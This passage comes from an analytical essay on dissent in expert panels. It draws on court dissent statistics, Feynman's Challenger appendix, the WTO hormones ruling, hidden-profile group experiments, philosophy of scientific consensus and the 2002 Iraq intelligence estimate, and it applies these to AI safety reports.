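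500 ÷ 250,000 = 1 in 500

for each engine on each mission, before adding the faults that NASA knew about and had not fixed.

The engineers disagreed among themselves. For the main engines, those at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, those at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The famous contrast between engineers and managers is therefore less clear in the appendix. Feynman's own estimate for the whole shuttle was "of the order of a percent", though he said it was difficult to be more accurate. He was about right, as NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 missions, or about 1 in 68.

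Feynman also explained how managers had convinced themselves that the shuttle was safe to fly. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Even if the bridge stays up, the design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

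*Feynman's Challenger appendix*, a personal blog post, says that Feynman's contribution to the commission's report was put in an annex because it was controversial. The post is weak evidence of what happened inside the commission, and a long technical study of engines and computers would have suited an appendix anyway.

The appendix is probably the best-remembered part of the inquiry. Feynman was already famous, but the writing helped. The two probabilities are easy to understand, and people still quote his last line, that "reality must take precedence over public relations, for nature cannot be fooled". A committee would have found it hard to agree on a sentence like that. The text also circulated separately from the official volumes. The magazine that printed Feynman (1987), his own account of the investigation, offered to send readers a copy of the appendix.

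Being remembered is still different from changing policy. The appendix's fame doesn't show which of NASA's later decisions would have been different without it.

### What helped a dissent to succeed

In the short term, the success of a minority report seems to have depended most on whether the government already wanted what the dissenters proposed. This is the simplest explanation for why England and Scotland acted differently on the same report about long-term care. The Poor Law minority had a fuller programme, famous authors and an organised campaign, but failed to persuade the government of the day.

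In two cases, British policy soon ended up closer to the dissenters' position, and in both the dissenters had asked for less than the majority. Joffe and Lipsey wanted to spend less, and Greengross and Davies wanted a narrower ban. The dissenters who asked for more than the majority wanted to end the Poor Law, ban embryo research or close special schools, and none of them succeeded at the time. Five cases are very little evidence, but the pattern is plausible because governments often find it easier to trim a recommendation than to go beyond it.

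An idea was more likely to last if the dissent set out a complete alternative, even a short one. Officials reading the surrogacy dissent decades later could have seen who would license the agencies, who could run them and how couples would reach them. The Australian commissioners' proposal was also complete, with dates for each stage, but no government was willing to adopt it.

Campaigns outside the panel kept minority proposals under discussion from one government to the next. The Webbs printed and promoted their own report, and surrogacy organisations pressed for a review, which reached conclusions much like those of the 1984 dissent. But opponents of a dissent can campaign too, and they won on embryo research.

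A concrete number made a dissent easy to repeat and check. Ministers and journalists could quickly compare the £300 million alternative with the other care plan, and later readers could test Feynman's prediction of 1 in 100. A number could not have helped the three dissenters on embryo research in this way, because they thought destroying embryos was wrong however much good came of it.

### The dissents nobody remembers

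These cases can't show how often dissents succeed, because people tend to study a dissent only after something has made it famous. Admirers of Webb wrote centenary articles about the Poor Law minority report, and it has a place in the history of a university she helped to found. Dissents that had no effect don't get this attention, so examples collected from books and articles will include too many successes.

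The influence of minority reports can also be underestimated. A civil servant drafting a bill may borrow an idea from a dissent without recording its source, and ministers have little reason to credit a defeated minority when they can claim the idea as their own.

A policy's resemblance to a minority report is also poor evidence that the report influenced it. If a majority recommends free care for everyone and a minority recommends a small subsidy, almost any government decision will be closer to one recommendation than to the other. The minority would sometimes look successful even if no minister had read its report.

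A fairer study would take every report from one kind of panel over a fixed period, list all the dissents before checking what governments did, and compare how often governments followed the minority with how often they followed the majority. The majority rate matters because governments often ignore majorities too. The Bundestag's 71 special votes on AI would be a useful place to start because they include dissents that nobody has quoted since.

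## What does judicial dissent achieve, and does it carry over to expert panels?

Forgotten dissents are easier to count in courts because courts publish their judgments in long series, later judges cite the opinions they rely on, and some courts track whether governments comply with their rulings. Researchers can therefore choose a sample of dissents first and then find out what became of them.

### Open courts and secret ones

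On the US Supreme Court, any of the nine justices can publish a signed dissent of any length. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) reports that at least one justice did so in about 62% of the cases decided between 1952 and 2008. Justices can also write a concurring opinion, which accepts the result but often gives different reasons, and about 40% of cases had one.

Judges on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court have been able to attach signed separate opinions to a judgment since the early 1970s. *Dissent, Legitimacy, and Public Support for Court Decisions* (Bentsen, 2019) recounts that Norway's Supreme Court has published individual opinions since 1863. The court had resisted the change for over four decades because it feared for its reputation. About one in five of its decisions now has a dissent.

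The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes no separate opinions by its judges, according to The Loop's *The dilemma of dissent*, and neither do the constitutional courts of France and Austria. Readers of an EU judgment never learn how the judges voted. In many cases, though, they can read a signed opinion by an advocate general, a member of the court who advises the judges before they decide. The losing argument may therefore be public, but readers can't tell whether any judge agreed with it.

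Keeping votes secret protects judges from whoever decides whether to reappoint them. Governments appoint the EU court's judges for six years and can reappoint them, so a published dissent would show each government how its own nominee had voted. German constitutional judges have less to fear because they serve a single 12-year term.

Supporters of open dissent argue that a majority checks its reasoning more carefully if it expects public criticism, and that later judges can return to the losing argument. The party that lost can also see that someone on the court took its side seriously. Opponents reply that a split makes the result look like a matter of who happened to be on the bench. The US Chief Justice, John Roberts, holds that closely divided decisions make it harder for the public to accept his court as nonpartisan, according to ABA Journal's *Is the public more accepting of unanimous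 SCOTUS opinions?*

### A dissent that became law

In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy by five votes to four. In one of the two dissents, Justice John Paul Stevens argued that a majority's traditional disapproval of a practice is not enough to justify a law against it, and that the constitutional protection of liberty covers the intimate choices of unmarried as well as married people. In *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), the Court struck down a similar Texas law, quoting both points and saying that Stevens's analysis "should have been controlling in *Bowers* and should control here".

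The later judges could do this because Stevens had left them a finished argument. But it took 17 years, and by 2003 most of the 1986 justices had left the Court. Only two of the five in the 1986 majority remained, and neither voted to overrule the decision.

Epstein and her co-authors mention that some famous dissents became law but don't estimate how many. Their citation counts give a rough upper limit. They examined all the Supreme Court's opinions from its 1963, 1980 and 1990 terms, which included 206 cases with a single dissenting opinion. The Court never cited 175 of those dissents in a later case, so it cited at most 31, or 15%. Most citations fall far short of adopting an argument. The limit is rough because judges can borrow reasoning without citing its source.

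The counts may also understate how useful dissent is. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a judge with a very damaging objection can usually get the majority to compromise, so the dissents that are published tend to be the weaker ones. If that is right, the counts miss the most influential objections, because those led to a compromise instead of a published dissent.

### Why judges keep their disagreements to themselves

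Posner, then a federal appeals judge, and his co-authors described "dissent aversion", the reluctance of judges to dissent even when they disagree. A dissent takes time to write, and it annoys colleagues, who have to answer it and may be less cooperative in a later case.

Dissent creates extra work for the majority, which can be measured by the length of its opinions. In a random sample of 1,025 published decisions by federal appeals courts, majority opinions averaged 3,354 words without a dissent and 4,733 with one. The gap was still nearly 1,400 words after the researchers allowed for the type of case and the court's workload. This gives some support to the claim that dissent disciplines the majority, although a longer opinion isn't necessarily a better one. In the Supreme Court, a lone dissent added about 1,000 words to the majority opinion if the majority mentioned it and far fewer if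 it didn't.

Reluctance can hide a lot of disagreement. In one of the authors' examples, Republican presidents appointed five of a court's 12 judges and Democratic presidents appointed seven. Three judges hear each case, and a judge dissents only when the other two come from the opposite camp. The two camps disagree in 40% of those cases, but the odd one out publishes only a quarter of the disagreements. A Republican appointee sits with two Democratic ones 38% of the time, so the share of cases in which that judge dissents is

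0.38 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 3.8%

For a Democratic appointee, the same calculation gives 1.8%. Across the whole court, judges would disagree in nearly a third of cases but publish a dissent in about 8%. The actual dissent rate in the sample was also just under 8%, but the authors chose their inputs for illustration, so the match doesn't prove that real judges hide three out of four disagreements.

The Supreme Court could simply have more dissents because it has more judges. To test this, the authors suppose that each judge independently favours one side with probability *p*. The chance that *n* judges are not unanimous is then

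1 − *p*ⁿ − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.7, the chance of a split is 63% with three judges and 96% with nine, about one and a half times as high. The authors estimate that the Supreme Court's actual dissent rate is about seven times that of the appeals courts, so court size explains only a small part of the difference.

For the 32 members who advised on the first international AI safety report, the same formula gives about a 97% chance that at least one would reject a disputed claim, even if each had a 90% chance of accepting it. Members don't decide independently, and writers adjust a draft until most people can accept it. Still, the near-absence of dissent from a panel of that size is weak evidence that its members think alike.

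Judges also dissent less when they have more cases. A 10% increase in cases per judge was associated with a fall of about 7% in an appeals court's dissent rate. When Congress split one large appeals court in two in the early 1980s, its dissent rate dropped from 3.6% to 1.7%. Researchers attributed the drop to a rising caseload, rather than to judges in a smaller group sitting together more often and trying harder to get along. Expert panels probably lose some dissents for the same reason, since their members usually have other jobs and a fixed deadline.

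A dissent in an appeals court can draw a higher court's attention to a case. The Supreme Court agreed to hear 9.0% of appeals in which a lower-court judge had dissented, and 1.7% of the others. The comparison doesn't account for other differences between the cases, but judges choosing among thousands of petitions could well treat a dissent as a sign that a case needs a second look.

### Do governments obey split judgments less?

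A dissent may give the losing side a reason to resist. In 2005, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's ban on voting by prisoners. Lord Scott told the House of Lords in a debate about the judgment that five of the 17 judges had dissented, and that many people found them far more convincing than the majority. In 2015, Italy's Constitutional Court listed dissenting opinions among the signs that a line of European rulings might not be settled enough to bind Italian judges.

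The political scientists Naurin and Øyvind Stiansen tested whether such reactions are part of a wider pattern, in a 2020 study that Naurin summarises for The Loop. They first looked at 1,272 orders by the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which tells states to pay compensation, change laws or prosecute offenders. In 80 of them, a judge had dissented in the state's favour. A simple comparison found no significant difference in compliance, but most of the split orders required payments, which states usually make. After the researchers adjusted for the type of order and other differences, the average predicted chance of full compliance was 24% for split orders and 56% for unanimous ones.

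Across 3,735 judgments from the European court, states took a median of about 51 months to carry out each one. They took about five months longer if at least one judge had sided with the state, and about eight months longer if three of seven had.

Controversial cases could produce both dissent and disobedience, so dissent may not cause the disobedience. Naurin and Stiansen controlled for several signs that a state had resisted from the start, such as the number of its early procedural objections. They warn that an unmeasured factor correlated at only 0.15 with both dissent and compliance could eliminate the Inter-American result. The 80 split orders came from only 11 judgments, and most dissenters were judges the accused state had appointed for that one case. Some of those dissents may have been an early sign that the government did not intend to comply.

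The European evidence is better on this point. It includes 425 judgments with a dissent in the state's favour, and the delay grew slightly, to about six months, when the researchers left out dissents by the accused state's own judge. Dissent therefore seems more likely than not to have a modest effect on compliance, though the large Inter-American figure is doubtful.

### What the public makes of a split

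In his experiment, Bentsen asked 1,085 people in Norway about three invented Supreme Court rulings, on asylum for children, employers' access to work phones, and disputes between neighbours. Some read that the judges were unanimous, some that they had split three to two, and some nothing about the vote. Everyone then rated how acceptable the ruling was.

A split vote did not significantly reduce acceptance of any of the rulings. For the asylum ruling, the most contentious of the three, it raised acceptance by about 9% compared with the group that read nothing about the vote. Unanimity raised it by about 5%, which was too little to rule out chance. Bentsen suggests that people saw a divided court as fair.

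That explanation is plausible, but he didn't test it directly, because he asked people only whether the ruling was acceptable. His estimates for split and unanimous rulings are also too close to show that a split makes a ruling more acceptable than unanimity does. People's existing opinions mattered far more. Among those who read nothing about the vote, acceptance of the asylum ruling was 53% lower for people who already disagreed with the outcome than for those who agreed with it.

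American experiments have produced mixed results. By Bentsen's account, Zink and colleagues found in 2009 that unanimity increased support for US Supreme Court decisions, even among people who disliked the outcome. In *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion* (2014), Salamone found that the effect depended on the subject. People who disagreed with a ruling on a contract dispute accepted it more readily if the court was unanimous, but on workplace privacy they preferred a divided court. All these experiments tested reactions to the vote more than to the dissenters' reasons, which few members of the public would read in full.

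### Where a panel stops resembling a court

A court has to decide for one side, but an expert panel can often write that the evidence is uncertain and leave the question open. Panel members therefore have less need to dissent, so the Supreme Court's 62% doesn't show how often a well-functioning panel should split. The comparison with courts is better for a panel that has to recommend one course of action. The Warnock committee, for example, had to recommend either allowing or forbidding the creation of embryos for research, and it divided almost evenly.

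Panels also rarely have anything like a concurring opinion. Joel Horowitz's appendix to the US firearms report was close to one, since he supported the majority's answer to Wilson for his own, more sceptical reasons. On most panels, a member in his position signs the common text, and readers assume all the signers had the same reasons.

The analogy is also weaker when a panel's dissents are short. A dissenting judge can set out the facts, the law and the result they would have reached. The National Academies' word limit leaves room for that kind of argument, but a footnote like the EU expert group's does not, so a later panel would find little in it to adopt.

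Lawyers also have a motive to seek out judicial dissents. In later cases, they search old opinions for anything that helps their client, and the other side looks for weaknesses in whatever they cite. A panel's dissent has no such readers unless a campaign takes it up, as the Webbs' supporters did with the Poor Law minority report.

The risk of disobedience carries over only in part, because nobody has to obey an advisory report, and a minister can ignore a unanimous panel as easily as a divided one. But a dissent can make ignoring the panel more respectable, as it did when the British government declined to fund free personal care. The experience of international courts with judges from the accused state is a reason to be careful with dissents by government nominees. A nominee on an AI panel may have sound scientific reasons to dissent, but readers should ask whether the dissent also suits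 the nominee's government.

Scientific dissenters have one advantage over dissenting judges. Stevens could win only if a later court agreed with him, but an expert's prediction that a safety test will fail can be right even if the panel disagrees, and anyone with the data can check it.

### Is next year's edition a later court?

The International AI Safety Report now appears about once a year, so a losing argument could be reconsidered much sooner than Stevens's was. New evidence about AI also arrives quickly. If a panel member dissented over how soon AI agents would be able to complete week-long programming projects, the next edition might already have results to compare with the forecast.

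However, those writers have no duty to go back to it. When a court overrules a precedent, it normally names the old decision and explains why it was wrong, which is how the Stevens dissent regained attention. An annual report's writers can replace a disputed sentence without mentioning that anyone objected, and may even adopt the dissenter's position by accident.

People under time pressure are less likely to return to old arguments. Epstein and her co-authors expect busy courts to re-examine their precedents less often, because following them saves effort. A team with a yearly deadline has the same reason to keep last year's structure. The International AI Safety Report has also had the same chair throughout, whereas the Supreme Court reversed its position on sodomy laws mainly because new judges had arrived.

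A new edition of a panel's report can correct disputed findings, somewhat as a later court can correct an earlier ruling, because new data may force a correction even if no one remembers the dissent. It helps much less with disputes over framing, such as whether the report should have covered human rights.

### When a government may rely on the minority

In some circumstances, a government can legally base a policy on a scientific dissent without waiting for a later panel to adopt it. The main authority for this is *EC-Hormones*, a 1998 ruling by the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which heard appeals in trade disputes and rarely published dissents of its own.

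The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. Under the WTO agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a government that restricts imports to protect health must normally base the restriction on a risk assessment. The Appellate Body had to decide how closely the restriction must match the assessment.

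The Appellate Body held that a risk assessment can set out dissenting scientific views alongside the mainstream one and doesn't need to reach a single conclusion. It observed that most governments follow the mainstream view, but that equally responsible ones may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Doing so does not in itself break the required link between the restriction and the risk assessment, especially if the risk is life-threatening and seems imminent. Whether that link exists depends on the facts of each case.

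The Europeans still lost. One scientist, George Lucier, had told the first-stage dispute panel that hormones in meat might cause a small number of breast cancers. The Appellate Body found his opinion insufficient because it did not come from his own research on hormone residues in meat, and the studies that had examined those residues supported the opposite conclusion. In a later round of the dispute in 2008, the Appellate Body added that a minority view must still be rigorous enough to count as reputable science.

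A dissent therefore needs evidence on the particular risk that the government wants to control, as well as an author with credentials. Neither Ireland's notes in the interim AI safety report nor the EU group's footnote would meet that test. A signed dissent of several pages, with data on one kind of AI system, would have a much better chance.

A well-referenced passage in the majority text could serve just as well as a formal dissent, because the Appellate Body allowed the risk assessment itself to present both views. A bare "some experts think" would be harder to defend, because the government would still have to show who those experts were and what they had studied.

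The ruling mostly helps governments that want to be stricter than the scientific mainstream. A government that doesn't want to restrict a product has no import restriction to justify, so a minority opinion warning of a risk is more useful here than one offering reassurance.

For AI, the ruling is at most an analogy, because a government that restricted imports of AI products would usually have to defend the restriction under other trade agreements, which have different tests. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, before it could rule on how far any of those agreements lets a government rely on a minority view about AI.

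## How does the right to dissent change what a panel writes?

A right to dissent can change a report even if nobody uses it, because members know about it while they are still arguing over the draft. It may give the minority leverage, since a majority that fears a published split may concede some wording in advance. It can also have the opposite effect, because the majority can keep its own text unchanged and tell dissenters to put their objections in an annex.

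### When each effect is likely

A dissent annex can weaken or strengthen an objector's bargaining position, depending partly on what the objector could do without it. If the panel needs unanimity, the annex weakens the last objector's position because the majority can publish without winning that member over. If the chair decides, an objector has little other influence, so the threat of a signed dissent strengthens the member's position.

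Leverage also requires a majority that cares about looking united and believes the minority's threat to dissent. Release is more likely where splits are routine. The German parliament's commission on AI, for example, already had 71 special votes, so another would hardly have embarrassed it. Leverage is more likely in disputes over framing, because a panel can soften an adjective in a minute but might need months to answer a new question.

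Dang's paper on minority reports describes a psychology project that planned for dissent from the start. The Many Smiles Collaboration brought together 21 laboratories to test whether making a facial expression affects how people feel. Its members included supporters and critics of that idea, and any of them could publish a dissenting opinion alongside the paper. None did, and the authors covered their disagreements in the main text. They said this was because the disagreements were minor, though the result would look the same if members had successfully used the option as leverage over the main text. They also thought the option had reassured members that they would get credit for their work even if they could not agree.

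The threat of dissent can make a report worse, because leaving something out is often the easiest concession for a majority to make. Dang recounts that the IPCC's fourth assessment left out how much melting polar ice sheets would add to sea-level rise because its authors could not agree on the amount. Its sea-level projections turned out to be well below later observations. Its authors were looking for consensus, though, and may not have faced any threat of dissent.

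A member can also bargain on behalf of an industry or a government. Dang considers capture by special interests perhaps the most pressing objection to minority reports, and recommends that members sign both the majority and minority positions. But when a threat to dissent succeeds, no dissent appears, so readers can't detect the threat from the signatures.

### A panel of 30 with invented numbers

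A simple model shows why the number of dissents is hard to interpret. Suppose each member's view is a point on a line measuring how dangerous they think a certain kind of AI system is. The draft is at 0. Of the 30 members, 18 are also at 0, 10 are at 3 and two are at 8. Members are reluctant to dissent, so each signs a dissent only if their view is more than 5 points from the text.

When the panel's text is at 0, the two members at 8 publish dissents. The 10 members at 3 also disagree with the text, but not enough to sign a dissent. Readers see two dissents, although 12 members disagree.

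Now suppose the majority moves the text to 3. The two members at 8 are only 5 away, so they no longer sign. The 10 in the middle are satisfied. The 18 who liked the original draft are now 3 away from the text, which is too close for them to sign either. No dissents appear, although 20 members disagree. The total distance between the members and the text has also grown:

Text at 0: (10 × 3) + (2 × 8) = 46

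Text at 3: (18 × 3) + (2 × 5) = 64

The number of dissents in a report depends on how hard it is for members to sign a dissent as well as on how much they disagree, so a report with no dissents can be further from its members' views than a report with two.

The burden of signing also determines how much leverage the two outliers have. The table shows how much the majority would have to change the text to prevent every dissent.

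| Cost of signing | Smallest move that prevents every dissent | Members who disagree with the new text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0 | 12 |
| 7 | 1 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Below 4 | No move is enough | Does not apply |

If the burden of signing a dissent is 8 or more, nobody would carry out a threat to dissent, so the majority can ignore it. As the burden falls, the majority has to concede more. Below 4, any text would be too far from one end of the panel or the other, so the majority can't avoid a split and has less reason to try. Making dissent easier therefore gives the outliers more leverage up to a point, beyond which it lets them voice their disagreement instead. Members in the middle may still have some leverage. At a burden of 2, moving the text by 1 would leave two dissents instead of the 12 the original draft would have had.

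The model assumes that the majority would make any concession to avoid a split, but real members might prefer two dissents to a text they don't believe. It also unrealistically assigns every member the same cost of dissenting. If one of the two outliers were an official with a cost of 9, only the other would sign the dissent, and readers might take that member for a lone eccentric.

### What signing costs

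The most obvious burden of writing a dissent, for panel members as for judges, is the time it takes. A dissenter also has to write without help from most of the panel.

Members also have reputations to protect. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts*, the philosopher John Beatty suggests that scientists on committees hide their disagreements partly to protect their status as experts (quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Masking Expert Disagreement*). *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* (Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, 2014) includes a similar concern in a mathematical model, in which experts voting on whether to approve an innovation care about personal "disesteem" as well as about whether the committee decides well. As the title suggests, this can make a large committee too cautious. The model is about votes, but a panel member deciding whether to sign a dissent may weigh the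 same things.

Dissenting may also hurt a member's chances of being appointed again, since the people who choose the next panel may prefer members who were easy to work with. An official nominated by a government would need courage to object to a report that their ministry supports, but could even benefit from dissenting if the ministry dislikes the report, because the dissent would please their employer.

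The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran panels of experts on disputed medical questions from 1977 to 2013. According to Dang, the panels produced more than 160 consensus reports but only three minority reports, even though one of the programme's directors compared it to the Supreme Court. The burden of dissenting could explain this, but so could the choice of members. The NIH looked for people with no financial or career interest in the topic, so probably few of them began with views that differed greatly from any draft. It is just as hard to tell why the AI safety reports contain so few signed notes.

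### Real and pretended dissenters

Moving the text towards a dissenter's view doesn't necessarily improve it. Psychologists studying whether dissent helps a group think better have found different results depending on whether the dissenter is sincere.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one such experiment, by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth. Participants discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the experimenters had scripted. On the first ballot, participants learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation, while the third either agreed or argued for a high amount. In some groups the dissenter presented this as a real opinion, and in others the experimenter had openly asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so any difference in participants' reactions came from whether they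 thought the dissenter was sincere. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to reinforce the view they already held. They then tested a sincere dissenter against three kinds of devil's advocate: one who really held the assigned view, one who held the opposite view, and one whose view the group didn't know. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed, and the sincere dissenter did better than the assigned ones. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth explained that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

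Assigned dissent may still be better than none. Reviews of earlier research found that it improved group decisions, though possibly because it gave the discussion more structure. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a planning task and compared a devil's advocate with dialectical inquiry, which sets two plans against each other. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer. Both methods were staged, so the study can't show how either compares with sincere dissent.

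This research suggests that appointing a devil's advocate to a panel is a poor substitute for keeping a member who disagrees. A right to dissent could help by making it easier for that member to stay, but it could also do harm if the member decides early to write an annex and stops arguing with the others.

### When the group has the answer but no member does

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps groups find the right answer. They asked 135 groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The full information showed that candidate C was clearly the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad.

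Each of the three students had only part of the information about the four candidates. They all knew C's bad points, but most of C's good points were split among them. Each student also knew all the good points of the other candidates and only some of their bad ones, so C looked worst to all three students. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups can solve it only by sharing what each member knows.

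The researchers asked for everyone's first choice and then formed groups that agreed or disagreed. Every group had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Group before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

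Disagreement helped even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed discussed 71% of the information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed, and talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. Members of one group that agreed mentioned no information. They compared their preferences, found that they matched and stopped. The success rate did not differ significantly between groups where one member disagreed with the other two and groups where all three disagreed with each other.

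When no member preferred C, the benefit of disagreement was only just statistically significant, and almost three-quarters of the groups that disagreed still chose the wrong pilot. The first hidden-profile study, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, found no benefit from disagreement. Its groups chose correctly 12% of the time when members' information pointed to different candidates and 24% when it pointed to the same one. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues controlled members' starting preferences more carefully, so their result deserves more weight. But they could not assign students to groups completely at random, especially the few who preferred C.

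The unanimity rule also limits what the experiment can show about dissent annexes. Students who disagreed had to keep talking until everyone accepted one candidate, and couldn't write a separate note instead. The results are good evidence that disagreement within a group helps, but they can't show how much of the benefit would remain if members could record their disagreement in an appendix instead of resolving it.

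### How much are student groups like expert panels?

AI risk panels face something like a hidden profile. A biologist may know why a laboratory test of an AI model is misleading, while a security researcher knows how easily someone could steal the model. The rest of the panel may not worry much about either fact until someone puts the two together. Panels could also stop discussing too soon, like the students who agreed at once.

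Panels also have advantages over the students, who had to memorise their information and discuss it without notes. Experts can circulate papers, check each other's claims and return to an argument weeks later, so they should lose fewer facts. However, they are less likely to find out whether they were right. The students knew there was a best candidate, but a panel may have to describe a risk for which nobody has a good estimate.

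The students had no reason to hide anything, and choosing correctly entered them in a draw for music vouchers. Toma and Butera's *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* compares cooperation with competition in this kind of task because members of real groups often have competing interests. A company scientist might not want to tell a panel about a failed safety test, and a government nominee might not be allowed to. Disagreement won't bring out information that a member has decided to withhold.

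How much panel members participate may also matter. De Dreu and West (2001), in *Minority dissent and team innovation*, proposed that dissent leads to innovation only in teams whose members take a large part in decisions, and tested this in two studies. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues criticise research of this type, including a study by De Dreu and West, for relying on people's later ratings of how much they disagreed. The idea is still a reason for caution about the international AI safety report, because its advisory panel has only a limited part in the drafting.

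The finding that disagreement makes groups share more information probably applies to panels too, but the percentages don't, because they depend on how the researchers divided up the facts about four imaginary pilots.

### What does a panel's consensus assert?

A panel can publish a sentence that some of its members don't believe. In what the philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls joint acceptance, members openly agree to let a statement stand as the group's position, whatever they think of it, and are then supposed to be careful about contradicting it in public. The UN panel's statement that no member has to endorse every point describes roughly this kind of agreement.

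Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus*, think joint acceptance is too low a standard, because a group can agree on a statement so weak that it is almost empty. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel (2014), in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, give an example from biochemistry. Peter Mitchell published a table to show growing support for his theory of chemiosmosis. It listed some experts as partly convinced of the theory, when they were convinced of only part of it. The version that everyone accepted had so little content that even his strong opponents could endorse it.

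Beatty and Moore don't want to require unanimity either. *Scientists speaking with one voice* (Gibson, 2015) quotes them calling that requirement "pernicious" because it encourages scientists to report agreement where there is none. They propose deliberative acceptance, in which members let a statement stand because they think the group discussed it well. Members in the minority have to feel that the others heard them and treated them as equals. A persistent minority then makes the report more credible, because readers can see that the majority's position faced a serious alternative.

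Under joint acceptance, signing a dissent comes close to breaking an agreement with colleagues, which further discourages dissent. Under deliberative acceptance, a dissenter can oppose a conclusion and still confirm that the panel reached it fairly. The 1988 Appleton guidelines on stopping medical treatment came close to deliberative acceptance. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, reports that the group of 33 endorsed them as a whole, apart from minority dissents on two matters of detail.

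Kosolosky and Van Bouwel object that deliberative acceptance requires too much of the minority, which must concede that it got a fair hearing and lost. Many minorities never concede that. Thomas Metzinger let the EU's ethics guidelines stand as his group's position, but he complained that industry had dominated them. He jointly accepted the text but apparently not the quality of the process behind it. Miller also doubts whether the proposal would work in practice, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*.

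The philosopher Miriam Solomon is more sceptical of such panels. She argues that the NIH panels usually met after researchers had already reached a consensus, so they could publicise it but not settle the science. By Miller's account, she thinks a consensus statement is premature if the evidence is too weak and redundant if it is clear, so a panel is useful only in between. She also worries that discussion pushes members towards conformity, and would prefer to collect their independent judgements and combine them. *Consensus in Science* (Solomon 2001) points out that science has often progressed without consensus and calls for a theory of dissent instead.

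Kosolosky and Van Bouwel reply that Solomon examined only two of more than 150 NIH conferences in detail and didn't explain why those two were typical. They also mention that an American panel in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 reached different conclusions about breast cancer screening, which would be odd if panels only announced what researchers already agreed on. Solomon can answer that countries have different budgets and values, but then panels have a real job, which is to work out what the evidence means for a particular country's policy.

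The pilot experiment counts against relying on independent judgements alone. In some groups, members disagreed and nobody preferred C before the discussion. A vote at that point could not have chosen C, but 26% of these groups chose it after talking. This shows that combining opinions can fail badly when each expert has a different part of the evidence. It doesn't refute Solomon in general, because the researchers designed the task to reward discussion.

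Pham (2020), in *Consensus and Collaboration in Contemporary Scientific Practice*, distinguishes consensus reached by counting opinions from consensus reached by working together. No single IPCC author has the knowledge to judge a whole report, so she thinks readers should ask how well the collaboration worked, including whether members treated each other with respect and could report grievances to someone outside. Similarly, an economist who signs a long report on AI can't personally vouch for its chapter on biological weapons. If the same economist dissents from a paragraph about wages, the dissent may be a better guide to what they believe than the signature.

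## Do readers notice a dissent, and what does it do to their trust?

Most people who act on an expert report read only a summary, a press release or a briefing note, and any of these can omit a dissent. The executive summary of the interim AI safety report left out Ireland's notes, and the press release for the US firearms report didn't reveal which way the dissenter leaned.

A US intelligence report on Iraq from October 2002 left a much fuller record of how dissents get lost. Several agencies objected by name to parts of it. Members of Congress could read the full text days before they voted on going to war, while the public got a different version. Senate investigators later compared the two versions with each other and with officials' speeches.

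### Where the objections stood

The report was a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' most formal assessment of a security issue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011). About six agencies worked on it, and its roughly 90 classified pages opened with a few pages of key judgments.

Much of the argument was about aluminium tubes. According to a later New York Times investigation, the agencies had learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them from Hong Kong. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the part a bomb needs. They treated the purchase as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

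The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes but accepted that the nuclear programme was under way. The State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) rejected both claims. It thought Saddam Hussein still wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it found no compelling case for a comprehensive programme. INR thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. It relied on Energy's technical judgement that they were poorly suited to centrifuges, and also cited the very large quantities Iraq was buying, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and how little care it had taken to hide the purchases.

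In the National Intelligence Estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), Energy got one bracketed 22-word sentence at the end of a bullet point, with no reasons. INR got two paragraphs at the end to explain its view, and a note in the opening paragraph directed readers to them. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, INR also had a text box in the body of the estimate. Few of the advisory panels described so far gave a dissenter as much prominence as INR had.

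Another of INR's objections was much harder to find. On page 24, the estimate described reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. INR called these claims "highly dubious", but did so on page 84, at the end of its comments on aluminium tubes. A reader who wanted to check the uranium claim had no reason to look there.

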